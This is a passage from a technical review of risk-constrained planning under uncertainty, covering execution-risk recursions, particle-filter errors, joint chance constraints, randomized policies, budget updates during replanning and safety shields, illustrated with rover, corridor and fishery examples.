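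One can also compute the risk by multiplying survival probabilities. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, write the probability of staying safe as the probability of being safe now, times the average over observations of the probability of being safe next, and so on to the horizon. Each belief is computed from the safe part of the previous one. In the corridor, the product for two steps is 0.95 × 0.9737 = 0.925, so the risk is 0.075. As the robot survives more steps, a bad corridor becomes less likely and the factors approach 1, so the product never falls below 0.9.

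### How earlier work counted failures

Before 2016, work on constrained POMDPs (C-POMDPs) mostly limited an expected total cost. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) allows this total to be either the sum of costs until the run reaches a terminal state or an infinite sum that discounts later costs. To limit failures, the designer gives each failure a cost of 1.

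This works exactly in one of the paper's examples, where a monitor watches a noisy signal and has to raise an alarm soon after the source changes. An alarm before the change incurs a penalty of 1. Any alarm also ends the run, so the penalty can occur at most once, and its expected total is the probability of a false alarm.

A second example, the maintenance of bridges and aircraft frames, doesn't fit as well. Isom and colleagues want a limit on the probability of failure, such as "no more than one in a million", but they propose a discounted total over an infinite horizon. A replacement part can also fail, which adds to the total, and a failure far in the future adds almost nothing. The total reasonably measures how often and how soon failures happen, but it isn't the probability that one ever happens.

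Undurti and How (2010), in *An Online Algorithm for Constrained POMDPs*, plan during the run. Their algorithm looks ahead a fixed number of steps, estimates the cost beyond that point from a cautious policy computed in advance, and discards branches that would break the limit. The limit still bounds the expectation of a quantity, not a probability. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) makes this point about constrained POMDPs in general and cites Undurti and How's work as an example.

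With a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe state and no discounting, the expected cost obeys

C(b) = f(b) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) C(b′ₒ)

where b′ₒ is the ordinary updated belief. This formula lacks the factor 1 − f(b), and it carries the unsafe part of the belief forward. In the corridor it gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for two steps and 0.5 for ten. A designer who reads this expected cost as a probability is assuming that the run ends at the first failure, or that only the first failure has a cost.

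Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on how the C-POMDP literature handled chance constraints. In practice, the planner no longer needs a model in which every failure is terminal. It can use a model in which the robot hits the wall and keeps driving, and still count only the first collision.

The older methods still work if the costs are defined correctly. Khonji and colleagues show how to turn any chance-constrained POMDP into a C-POMDP. They use safe beliefs to calculate in advance how much risk each sequence of actions and observations adds, and treat that amount as the cost. In the corridor, the first step has a cost of 0.05. The second has a cost of 0.95 × 0.0263 = 0.025, which is the probability that the robot first hits the wall on that step. The total is again 0.075.

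### Does the agent notice that it has failed?

Khonji and colleagues define a risky state as one in which the agent can take no further action. This gives them a reason to use safe beliefs, because an agent that is about to act can't have been in a risky state earlier. The reasoning works for a drone that has crashed, but less well for the corridor robot, which may scrape the wall and carry on without detecting the contact.

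The recursion gives the right probability in both cases, because nothing that happens after a first failure can change whether there was one. The agent's own belief differs between the cases. If the robot feels every strike, an uneventful step is evidence that the corridor is good, and its ordinary belief falls to 0.0526, as the safe belief does. If it feels nothing, it cannot distinguish an uneventful step from a strike, and its ordinary belief stays at 0.1.

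| After the first step | Robot feels strikes | Robot doesn't feel strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief in a bad corridor | 0.0526 if it felt nothing, 1 if it felt a strike | 0.1 |
| Safe belief in a bad corridor | 0.0526 | 0.0526 |
| Execution risk over both steps | 0.075 | 0.075 |

When the agent always notices, the recursion becomes simpler. Every belief the agent can hold is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe at the present step, and a report of "no strike" already does the conditioning. From a safe belief, the formula reduces to

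ER(b) = Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) ER(b′ₒ)

with an execution risk of 1 after any report of a strike. In the corridor this is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0263 = 0.075. The planner needs only one belief and one set of observation probabilities.

When the agent may fail without noticing, the planner must keep two beliefs for each history of actions and observations. It needs the ordinary belief to calculate the expected reward, since a robot that has unknowingly struck the wall may still collect reward. It needs the safe belief to calculate the risk. The observation probabilities also differ between the two beliefs.

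The second difference matters when an observation is noisy evidence of a failure. Suppose the robot may have struck the wall, with probability 0.2. At the next step, a damaged robot always rattles. An undamaged robot rattles only on rough floor, which it meets with probability 0.25. Its later risk is 0.4 on rough floor and zero on smooth floor. The execution risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.28, where 0.25 is the probability that an undamaged robot rattles. The ordinary probability of a rattle also includes damaged robots, so it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. A planner that used this probability in place of 0.25 would get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.328, because it would count some of the failed runs twice.

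If there are only a few possible observations, the planner can list them all and give each one two probabilities, one for computing the reward and one for the risk. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, the 2016 algorithm does this. When observations are continuous, such as distances from a laser scanner, the planner can't list them and can only draw samples. Drawing separate samples for the reward and the risk would require two belief trees, and it isn't obvious how to apply one policy consistently in both.

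They solve this with importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution using samples from another. The planner draws observations with their ordinary probabilities. For the risk calculation, it weights each observation by its probability given that the robot has been safe, divided by its ordinary probability. In the rattling example, a typical set of 100 samples contains 40 rattles and 60 silences. Each rattle gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 and each silence a weight of 0.75 / 0.6 = 1.25. The rattles then count as 25 samples and the silences as 75, which are the right proportions for a robot that has been safe. The estimate is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

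Zhitnikov and Indelman also offer a faster approximation that uses the safe beliefs and safe observations for the reward too. The planner then needs no weights, but it evaluates the reward as if the robot had never failed. Their analysis shows that this does little harm when the required probability of safety is close to 1. The analysis covers only a two-step horizon, however, and assumes that the robot receives the most likely observation.

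Their main proposal is to change the constraint. The recursion averages over observations, so low risks after some observations can offset a very high risk after another. In their example, three equally likely observations lead to beliefs with a risk of 0.9, 0 and 0. The average meets a budget of 0.3, even though one observation in three leaves the agent likely to fail. They would instead check the immediate risk of every belief along each sequence of observations, and require that a large enough share of the sequences pass at every step. This needs only ordinary beliefs, so it takes much less computation. A 2024 follow-up on constraints of this type, *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, also works in continuous domains and prunes dangerous actions from the tree.

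However, this change gives up the joint bound, much as per-step thresholds do. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticize the usual constraint for becoming harder to meet as the horizon grows, but that is unavoidable if the bound is to cover the whole run.

### When the belief is only approximate

The recursion is exact only if the beliefs are. In large problems, a planner usually can't store a probability for every state, so it uses a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states known as particles. The estimated risk is the share of particles (by weight) that lie in the unsafe set. This works well for common failures and badly for rare ones. If the true immediate risk is 0.1% and the planner draws its particles independently from the correct belief, the results are:

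| Number of particles | Probability that no particle is unsafe | Smallest estimate above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.01% |

With 100 particles, the estimate is correct on average, but nine times in ten it is zero, and otherwise it is at least ten times too high. To reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true risk, the planner would need about 100,000 particles for every belief at which it estimates a risk.

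Choosing between plans makes this worse, because the planner favours plans whose risk it underestimates. Suppose it compares 20 manoeuvres that each have a true risk of 5%, when the budget is 1%. It estimates the risk of each manoeuvre from a separate set of 100 particles. A manoeuvre passes if at most one of its particles is unsafe, which has a probability of 3.7%, so the probability that at least one of the 20 manoeuvres passes is 53%. If these dangerous manoeuvres earn more reward than the safe ones, the planner will pick one of them about half the time, at five times the permitted risk.

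A particle filter can also miss a danger even after strong evidence of it appears. Suppose a corridor has a 0.1% probability of containing a hole. A warning sign always stands in front of a hole, but 0.1% of corridors without a hole also have a sign. When the robot sees a sign, its estimated probability of a hole should rise to 50%. With 100 particles, however, there is a 90% probability that none includes a hole. An ordinary filter only changes the weights of its existing particles, so if none includes a hole, the estimated risk stays at zero even after the robot sees the sign.

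One remedy is to place extra particles in the dangerous states and give them smaller weights to compensate. If 50 of the 100 particles include a hole and together carry a weight of 0.1%, the filter does raise the probability of a hole to 50% when the robot sees the sign. This requires the designer to know in advance which unlikely states matter.

Some planners describe the belief by a normal distribution instead, which avoids random gaps but can get the shape wrong. Suppose a rover's belief puts it 3 metres from a cliff edge, with a standard deviation of half a metre, but there is a 2% probability that it has confused two landmarks and is really 5 metres further over, past the edge. Its true risk is 2%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as this belief puts only 0.04% of the probability beyond the edge, because it smooths the small separate cluster into a thin tail. The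 error is the same on every run, so running the planner again won't reveal it.

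## What does the best policy under a joint bound do, and when does it misbehave?

When the agent can see the state, researchers can compute the best policy under a joint bound without approximating the risk. That policy may involve a random choice at the start of the run that determines how the agent behaves. If staying safe greatly reduces performance, the agent may enter an unsafe state on purpose. After that, the bound gives it no reason to avoid unsafe states, because only ever having entered one counts. These behaviors follow from the constraint itself, so a better algorithm would not remove them.

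### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Suppose a rover is beside a patch of sand. Crossing the patch earns 3 more than going around it, but with probability 0.2 the rover gets stuck for a while, which counts as a failure. If the run has been safe so far, crossing adds to the execution risk. If the rover has already been stuck once, the run has already failed, so crossing adds no risk. The best action therefore depends on whether the rover has already been stuck, even though it is in the same place in both cases.

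Dynamic programming stores only one action for each state, so the action can't depend on whether the run has already failed. Schmid and colleagues (2023) solve this by adding a binary flag, b, to the state, which is 1 while the run is safe and 0 from the first failure onwards. This at most doubles the number of states.

A mission often has to reach a target as well as stay safe. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) handles such tasks with a flag that takes three values: failed, safe so far, and arrived safely.

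### Putting a price on failure

The flag makes it possible to charge for failure once per run. The planner picks a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises the expected reward minus λ times the execution risk. Only the runs that end with b = 0 pay the price, and they pay it at the last step:

Jₕ(s, b) = −λ(1 − b)

Jₜ(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Jₜ₊₁(s′, b′) ]

Jₜ(s, b) is the highest expected total reward a policy can get from step t onwards, and b′ equals b if s′ is safe and 0 if it is not. The paper instead minimises cost and subtracts λ if the run stays safe, which is equivalent. At λ = 20, crossing the sand adds an average penalty of 0.2 × 20 = 4 for a rover with b = 1, more than the 3 it gains, so it goes around. A rover with b = 0 incurs the penalty of 20 whichever route it takes, so it crosses.

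The right λ is the one that just meets the budget. Raising λ never raises the risk of the best policy, so the solver can find the right value by bisection:

1. Compute the policy with the highest reward. If it already meets the budget, stop.
2. Compute the safest policy. If even this one exceeds the budget, the problem has no solution.
3. Start with a range for λ from 0 to the difference in reward between these two policies, divided by the budget that the safest policy leaves unused.
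4. Solve the problem at the midpoint of the range. If the resulting risk is over the budget, keep the upper half of the range, and otherwise keep the lower half.
5. Repeat until the range is small enough, then mix the policies found at its two ends so that their average risk equals the budget.

The rover's three plans for reaching the outcrop illustrate the search. Driving straight earned a reward of 7 at a risk of 0.30, looking first earned 6.54 at 0.06, and the detour earned 4 at no risk. The state was hidden in that example, but the search uses only each plan's reward and risk. With a risk budget of 0.10, the initial range for λ is 0 to 3 / 0.10 = 30.

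| λ tried | Best plan at this price | Execution risk | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | look first | 0.06 | 0 to 15 |
| 7.5 | look first | 0.06 | 0 to 7.5 |
| 3.75 | look first | 0.06 | 0 to 3.75 |
| 1.875 | drive straight | 0.30 | 1.875 to 3.75 |

More rounds would narrow the range around 1.92, the penalty at which the two plans tie, but no penalty produces a risk of exactly 0.10. The last step reaches 0.10 by choosing between the two plans at random. If the rover drives straight with probability 1/6 and looks first otherwise, its risk is 0.10 and its expected reward is 6.62.

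The loss compared with the best possible policy is at most a quarter of the starting range, and this bound halves with every round of bisection. With a starting range of 30, the loss is below 0.00001 after twenty rounds. Schmid and colleagues point out that bisection is guaranteed to reach the optimum only in the limit. Their 2024 paper replaces it with linear programs that give the exact answer for finite problems.

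### Why can a lot beat every deterministic policy?

Suppose one plan earns 4 with no risk and another earns 10 with a risk of 0.2. Under a risk budget of 0.1, a planner that must choose without randomizing has to take the first plan. If it instead tosses a fair coin before the run and follows the chosen plan to the end, the risk is 0.1 and the expected reward is 7.

Plotting every deterministic policy with its risk on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis shows why a random draw never needs more than two policies. A draw between two policies can reach any point on the line segment between them, and draws over any number of policies fill the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The best result within the budget lies on the upper edge of this shape, which consists of corners, each a single policy, and the segments connecting them. Each segment's slope is the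 penalty λ per unit of risk at which both of its policies are optimal. Schmid and colleagues also show that a single draw at the start does as well as any policy that makes a new draw at every step and remembers the whole past.

Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016) prove in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* that, in general, a lottery over K + 1 policies is enough for K constraints. A mission with one joint budget for losing the rover and another for arriving late might therefore need three policies.

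They also show exactly how much a lot can gain. For any price λ, the highest value of

reward + λ × (budget − risk)

over all policies is a ceiling on what a policy within the budget can earn, because the added term can't be negative for such a policy. The rover's lowest ceiling is 6.62, at λ = 1.92. Its best single plan earns 6.54. The difference is called the duality gap, and a lot closes all of it.

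In one of the 2016 tests, a vehicle crosses a field with obstacles and must keep its probability of hitting one at or below 2%. The best randomized policy takes a long path (130.8 units on average, with a risk of 0.64%) in 17% of runs and a short path (98.7 units, 2.28%) in the other 83%, for an average length of 104.2. The deterministic solver returned only the long path. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of randomizing, because the deterministic solver also searches by adjusting a penalty on risk and can miss policies that lie below the upper edge of the chart. In 200 other problems with randomly placed obstacles, the randomized policy did better in only 37, and Ono and colleagues describe the improvement as often marginal.

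### Is it acceptable for the bound to hold only on average?

In the coin example, the bound holds before the toss, but afterwards the operator knows which half of the runs have a risk of 0.2, twice the budget.

This seems harmless for a machine that repeats the same task many times. Over 1,000 runs, the operator should expect about 100 failures whether every run has a risk of 0.1 or half have a risk of 0.2 and the rest have none. It is harder to defend for a mission that happens once. According to Ono and colleagues, the operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity decided on course corrections before atmospheric entry using minimum probabilities of a successful landing, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Suppose Spirit's operators had tossed a coin between a trajectory with an 86% chance of success and one with a 96% chance. The average would have met their standard, but if the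 toss had come up for the 86% trajectory, they would have had to fly it knowing that it fell short and that a safer one was available.

A reasonable defense of randomized policies is that a joint bound averages over chance events anyway, so even a deterministic policy may run a high risk on an unlikely branch. A deterministic policy can also use the environment as its source of randomness, for example by taking the dangerous route only if the first gust of wind comes from the left. A ban on randomized policies would not prevent this. Still, following a coin toss is much harder to justify, because the toss, unlike most gusts, doesn't change which route is better.

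A designer who objects to choosing at random between the two policies from the bisection can use the safer one, which meets the budget by itself. This gives up only 0.08 of the expected reward in the outcrop example, but 3 out of 7 in the coin example.

### How the optimal policy behaved in simulation

Schmid and colleagues compared their method with the 2015 dynamic programming algorithm of Ono, Pavone and colleagues, which adds a penalty of λ for every unsafe step instead of once per run. In their first test, a vehicle moves at constant speed under random disturbances, and its cost grows with its distance from a central point. The vehicle has to avoid a restricted area for 20 steps with probability 0.9.

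With λ tuned so that both policies were safe in 90% of runs, the optimal policy had an average cost of 7,260, against 7,580 for the older method. Its cost was 4% lower because a vehicle that strayed into the restricted area carried on through, whereas under the older method it left as fast as possible. A designer who cares how long the vehicle stays in the area would consider the optimal policy's behavior worse.

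The difference was larger when the unsafe area covered the states with the lowest cost. With a required safety of 60%, the optimal policy had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the older method. At a required safety of only 10%, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. When the older method chose its policy in the same way but measured the risk exactly, its cost fell from 4,113 to 3,330, so less than a third of the gap came from overestimating the risk, and the rest came from penalizing the same failed run repeatedly. These safety levels are far below what a real mission would require, and the gap between the two methods narrowed as the required safety rose.

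In the third test, a fishery, the controller sets the fishing effort for 100 steps and has to keep at least 13 units of fish in the water throughout, with probability 0.75. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. The optimal policy caught 130 units on average and the older method 122, again with the same true probability of staying safe. The optimal policy fished harder early on, and when a collapse became likely it tried to catch whatever was left. The older method held back until near the end and then deliberately crashed the stock, because it is penalized for each step below the limit and few steps remained.

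The optimal method also needed slightly less computation. After a run has failed, λ no longer affects the best action, so the solver can compute the policy for all failed states once and reuse it in every round. Each round then covers only the states where the run is still safe. In the 60% test, 20 rounds brought the guaranteed loss below one millionth.

The main limit is the number of variables in the state. The vehicle needed a grid of 50 × 50 positions, and every further variable multiplies the number of grid points. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (Schmid, Choi and colleagues, 2026) handles a quadcopter with 12 state variables by planning over only the two that are subject to noise. However, its planner maximises the probability of success and doesn't trade it against cost.

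### Failing on purpose

Suppose a delivery robot uses 10 units of energy per trip, always arrives if it sets out, and must deliver with a probability of at least 60%. Failing to deliver is the only possible failure. The best policy under the joint bound keeps the robot at the depot in a random 40% of runs, which cuts average energy use from 10 units to 6. This policy meets the requirement exactly, but hardly anyone who wrote that requirement would want it.

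Schmid and colleagues warn that policies like this may be "controversial" for many applications. The same logic applies after an accidental failure. If a building's controller must keep an office below 26 °C all summer with probability 0.9, one afternoon above that limit makes the run a failure, and the cheapest course is then to switch the cooling off until autumn.

A policy benefits from failing on purpose only if the model gives a failed run a better value than the safe alternative. In the outcrop example it doesn't, because a rover that drives into the sand gets no reward for reaching the outcrop. But in a model with only costs, a crash counts as saving battery, because a crashed drone uses no more of it. A designer could remove the incentive by making every failed run worth less than any safe run, but that requires choosing a penalty for failure, which the risk budget was supposed to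 make unnecessary. Penalizing every unsafe step doesn't reliably remove the incentive, as the fishery example shows.

The 2023 paper concludes that the standard formulation suits systems that return to their starting state after each run, repeat the task indefinitely, and have constraints that stop mattering once violated. Simulated games fit these conditions better than most of the machines studied in this literature.

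### Counting only the safe runs

In June 2026, Schmid and colleagues proposed a different objective, which minimises the cost of safe runs and ignores the cost of unsafe ones. They argue that the energy a quadcopter used before it crashed is of no interest.

Their formulation gives every run a weight between 0 and 1. The planner minimises the average of weight times cost, and the weights of the safe runs, averaged over all runs, must reach the required safety level. Unsafe runs get a weight of 0. The planner can also give a weight of 0 to safe runs with very high costs. Otherwise it could lower the weighted average by making those runs unsafe, which is the behaviour the reformulation was meant to prevent.

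A single decision from the paper illustrates the difference. The agent can wait, which has a cost of 0 and always ends in failure, or try, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The probability of success must be at least 25%.

| Policy | Actual safety | Average cost of all runs | Weighted cost of the safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between waiting and trying | 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
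| Always try | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The standard objective averages cost over all runs, so the coin scores strictly better. Under the new objective the policies tie, because always trying reaches 25% with each successful run counted at half weight. The new objective therefore removes the reason to fail on purpose, but gives no reason to be safer than required.

To break such ties, the paper suggests a further optimisation to find the safest policy among those with the lowest weighted cost. As written, this step maximises the weighted share of safe runs, which is 25% for both policies in the example, so it would not separate them. To do that, it would have to count every safe run in full. The problem may rarely matter in practice, because Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ambiguity in problems with more than a few steps.

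The main experiments use a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target among obstacles within 15 steps, with a probability of 60%. Its cost is the total speed it commands. A run fails if the vehicle hits an obstacle or doesn't arrive in time. The average costs over 1,000 simulations were:

| Course | Standard: failed runs | Standard: successful runs | Standard: all runs | New: failed runs | New: successful runs | New: all runs |
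|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 9.84 | 6.85 | 16.23 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 9.46 | 6.75 | 14.31 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 8.47 | 6.83 | 12.63 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.85 | 4.10 | 7.04 | 5.93 |

Failed runs under the standard objective had a cost below 1 because most of these vehicles stayed near the start. On the course with a slit, loosening the safety requirement didn't lower the cost of successful runs and only increased the number of vehicles that never set out. Under the new objective, vehicles use the permitted risk to take shortcuts instead, such as driving through the slit in the obstacle. The cost of successful runs was 1% to 24% lower than under the standard objective.

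Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a collision is compared with a missed delivery. A vehicle that stays at the start misses its delivery, while one that fails in a shortcut hits something. In the experiments, both outcomes count as equally bad, and the new objective replaces many missed deliveries with collisions. For a delivery robot on a pavement, the standard policy might well be better. A separate, tighter joint budget for collisions would limit them, but the paper doesn't test one.

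The new method also takes more computation. Whether a run counts depends on its total cost, so the planner must include the cost so far in the state. This turned a grid of 50 × 50 positions into one of 50 × 50 × 225 points, and each value of λ took 80 to 110 seconds to solve. Twenty rounds of bisection would therefore take about half an hour. The paper also includes policies trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a grid. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, and the successful runs had lower costs than those from dynamic programming only on the simplest course. On the course with the slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut.

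A grid also introduces an error, because the planner treats every position in a cell as the same. Schmid and colleagues prove a bound on how much this error can reduce the probability of staying safe, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells. But with the noise and cell size in their experiments, the bound is several thousand, and it would have to be well below 1 to guarantee anything. The evidence that these policies are as safe as intended therefore comes from the simulations.

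The reformulation also doesn't specify how the policy should act after a failure. In the experiments, a run ends when the vehicle hits an obstacle, so there are no later actions to choose. If a rover can pull free of the sand and drive on, its run still has a weight of 0, so every later action is equally good under the new objective, including driving back into the sand.

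## How should the remaining budget be updated as the plan is carried out?

A planner that replans during a run has to track how much of its risk budget is left. A common mistake is to apply the original budget to each new plan. Suppose a rover has a budget of 1% for its whole mission and makes 50 plans in turn. Each plan has a 1% risk, all of it in the part the rover executes before replanning. Every plan meets the budget, but the rover survives all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so its total risk is 39.5%.

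Giving each plan a smaller budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) considers a vehicle that plans N steps ahead on a journey of T steps. If each plan gets a share N/T of the total budget, the vehicle can exceed that budget by a factor of N. This is because all of a plan's risk may fall on its first step, which is the only step the vehicle carries out before planning again. For example, with a budget of 1% for 100 steps and plans of 10 steps, each plan gets 0.1%, and the total risk over 100 steps can reach about 10%.

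### Dividing the budget among branches

The correct rule follows from the execution-risk recursion, in which the total risk is the immediate risk r plus (1 − r) times the average risk of the beliefs that may come next. To keep the total within Δ, the planner needs

average risk of the next beliefs ≤ (Δ − r) / (1 − r)

where the average weights each belief by its probability given that the agent has been safe so far. With Δ = 0.10 and r = 0.02, the next beliefs may carry an average risk of 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.0816. Simply subtracting r from Δ gives 0.08, which is slightly too strict because it ignores the fact that only surviving runs go on to use the rest of the budget.

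The rule limits only the average risk across observations, so the planner can divide the budget unevenly. Suppose two observations are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely branch carries a risk of 0.01, it uses 0.009 of the 0.0816. That leaves 0.0726 for the unlikely branch, which may therefore carry a risk of 0.73. The unlikely branch could even lead to certain failure if its probability were 0.08 and the other branch carried no risk. So a plan can meet a budget of 10% at the start and still permit near-certain failure after an unlikely observation.

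For the same reason, renewing the original budget can make a planner too strict as well as too lax. With a budget of 0.06, the rover that wants to reach the outcrop can look first and take the short route if the camera reports "firm", for an expected reward of 6.54. After that report, the short route has a risk of 0.087, so a planner that applied the limit of 0.06 again would reject it and take the detour. It would also take the detour after a report of "loose", so it would get a reward of 4 − 1 = 3 on every run, less than if it had never used the camera.

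Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid both errors for systems whose state can be observed. Each new plan must be at least γ times as likely to stay safe from the current state as the rest of the old plan, where γ is a factor of at most 1 that the designer chooses for each step. The probability that the whole run is safe is then at least the first plan's probability of safety multiplied by all the factors. If the first plan is 95% safe, the requirement is 90%, and the controller replans 49 times, each new plan may lower the probability of safety by about 0.11% of its current value. The controller can always satisfy this rule, even after very bad luck, by keeping the old plan.

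For a vehicle that can't observe the full state, Huang and colleagues instead keep a running total of the remaining budget. After each action, the planner subtracts two risks: that of a collision at the next step, and that of a collision during an emergency stop from there. If no later plan fits the remaining budget, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, whose risk the planner has already subtracted. The method relies on the union bound and subtracts the risk of a stop at every step, even if the vehicle never makes one. It also treats a stationary vehicle as safe, so it ignores collisions in which another driver hits the stopped vehicle. In a simplified driving simulation, the method met the required bound without falling far below it, whereas the comparison methods were either more cautious or exceeded the bound.

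### A limit at every reachable belief

All of these rules preserve the bound at the start of the run, so they still allow a very high risk after an unlikely observation. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, regard this as a fault in the way the problem is posed. They study constrained POMDPs and give the example of a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Driving over rocks costs 10, and the expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is equally likely to be rocky or clear, and the rover gets a noisy report on it only if it heads that way. In a simplified version, the choices are:

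| Situation | Tunnel A | Tunnel B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | no reward or cost yet; a report follows | reward 10, cost 5 |
| After a report of "rocky" | reward 12, expected cost 8 | reward 0, cost 5 |
| After a report of "clear" | reward 12, expected cost 2 | reward 0, cost 5 |

The best plan is to head for tunnel A and enter it regardless of the report. This earns 12, and its expected cost is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. But in half of all runs, the report raises the expected cost to 8 and the rover enters anyway, even though it could still keep to the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". A joint risk budget also allows it. If driving over rocks counts as failure, the plan's risk is 0.8 after one report and 0.2 after the other, which meets a budget of 0.5 on average.

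Their alternative, the recursively constrained POMDP (RC-POMDP), imposes the limit at every belief the policy can reach. At each one, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must not exceed the original limit. The planner can track this with an allowance that starts at the limit and falls by the expected cost of each action. If the model discounts later costs, the planner also divides the allowance by the discount factor at each step. The allowance after an action is the same whatever is observed, so a low cost after one observation can't offset a high cost after another. In the cave, the allowance is still 5 after a report of "rocky", which is too low to permit tunnel A. The best permitted plan is to take tunnel B from the start, for a reward of 10.

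Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose an optimal policy chooses between two actions at random. The two actions lead to separate sets of later beliefs, and each of those beliefs must meet the limit by itself. Both actions are therefore permitted, and the planner can take the one with the higher reward. Randomizing thus loses the advantage it has under a limit that applies only at the start.

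They also prove that RC-POMDPs obey Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal for the problem that remains. The planner therefore needs to know only the current belief and allowance. The original problem lacks this property. After a report of "rocky", the planner can't tell whether tunnel A is the right choice without knowing that it would have cost only 2 after a report of "clear". If the planner replans at that point with a limit of 5, it sends the rover to tunnel B, where the rover earns nothing. The average reward is then 6, even though taking tunnel B at the start would have earned 10.

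To solve RC-POMDPs, the paper offers an algorithm called ARCS, which first computes the policy with the lowest expected cost as a fallback. It then builds a tree of possible actions and observations by repeating three steps:

1. Extend the tree, half the time along the most promising actions and half the time at random.
2. Work back to the root. At each belief, choose the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose cost certainly fits the allowance.
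3. Remove beliefs at which even the lowest possible cost exceeds the allowance, and actions that another permitted action is certain to beat.

ARCS stops when the policy meets the limit at every reachable belief and its reward is within a chosen distance of the optimum. Any answer it returns is therefore correct, but on some problems it may never stop.

The experiments compare ARCS with CGCP, a 2018 algorithm for ordinary constrained POMDPs. In RockSample, a rover decides which rocks to collect after checking them with a noisy sensor. The tunnel problem is a larger version of the cave. "Over the limit" means the allowance fell below zero at some point in the run, which never happened with ARCS.

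| Problem | CGCP, one plan: runs over the limit | Reward | CGCP, replanning: runs over the limit | Reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

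CGCP's average costs were generally at or near the limit, so its high percentages don't mean that it failed at its own task. They show that concentrating cost on some observations is common and not limited to the cave example. Replanning usually reduced the problem but didn't remove it, and with four rocks it made the reward much lower and the share of runs over the limit much higher.

ARCS earned 2% to 39% less than CGCP's single plan. The stricter limit explains some of this gap, but some probably comes from a weaker search. When Ho and colleagues set the limit so high that it no longer restricted the policy, ARCS found a policy worth 14.9 on the seven-rock problem in five minutes, while a standard POMDP solver found one worth 23.9.

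### Is the original plan what the designer asked for?

Ho and colleagues concede that the self-destructive plan is "mathematically correct", because it meets the limit that the designer set. Wang and Gros offer an interpretation that supports this. Over many missions, at least the required share will succeed, however bad the odds become during some of them. A designer who cares only about how many rovers a fleet loses has no reason to spread the risk evenly over observations, and a limit at every belief reduces reward without giving that designer any benefit.

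The recursive limit is more attractive for a mission that happens only once, because operators who see a report of "rocky" know that the risk is now 0.8 and that a safer tunnel is open. A coin toss is hard to defend in such a mission for the same reason.

However, the recursive limit also applies when there is no safer option. Suppose an engine warning light comes on in one flight out of 1,000, and even the best emergency landing then fails 20% of the time. The total risk is 0.02%, but a limit of 1% at every belief would forbid the flight, because the risk after the warning is 20%. Now suppose the manufacturer removes the light, so the pilot flies on unaware of the fault and crashes in half of the flights that have it. The total risk rises to 0.05%, but the recursive limit permits this more dangerous flight because the risk stays below 1% at every belief.

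The complaint about the cave rover is that it passes up a safer alternative, not that it gets unfavorable information. A designer could address this more directly by keeping the joint budget and also limiting how much riskier an action may be than the safest one available.

### Shields that keep track of the budget

A shield checks each action an agent selects before the agent takes it, and replaces the action if it is too dangerous. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to try actions before it knows how good they are. The first shields of this kind, from 2018, were designed to rule out failure altogether. A shield for a risk budget must instead account for the risks the agent has already taken.

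*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes three dangers in a row, each with a 10% chance of failure. It can avoid the first two but not the third. If total risk is limited to 20%, the agent may face one of the avoidable dangers, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would make it 27.1%. So whether it may face the second depends on what it did at the first. The δ-shield, a popular design from 2020, uses only the present state and blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest action. Facing either avoidable danger raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a δ-shield has to allow both or block both.

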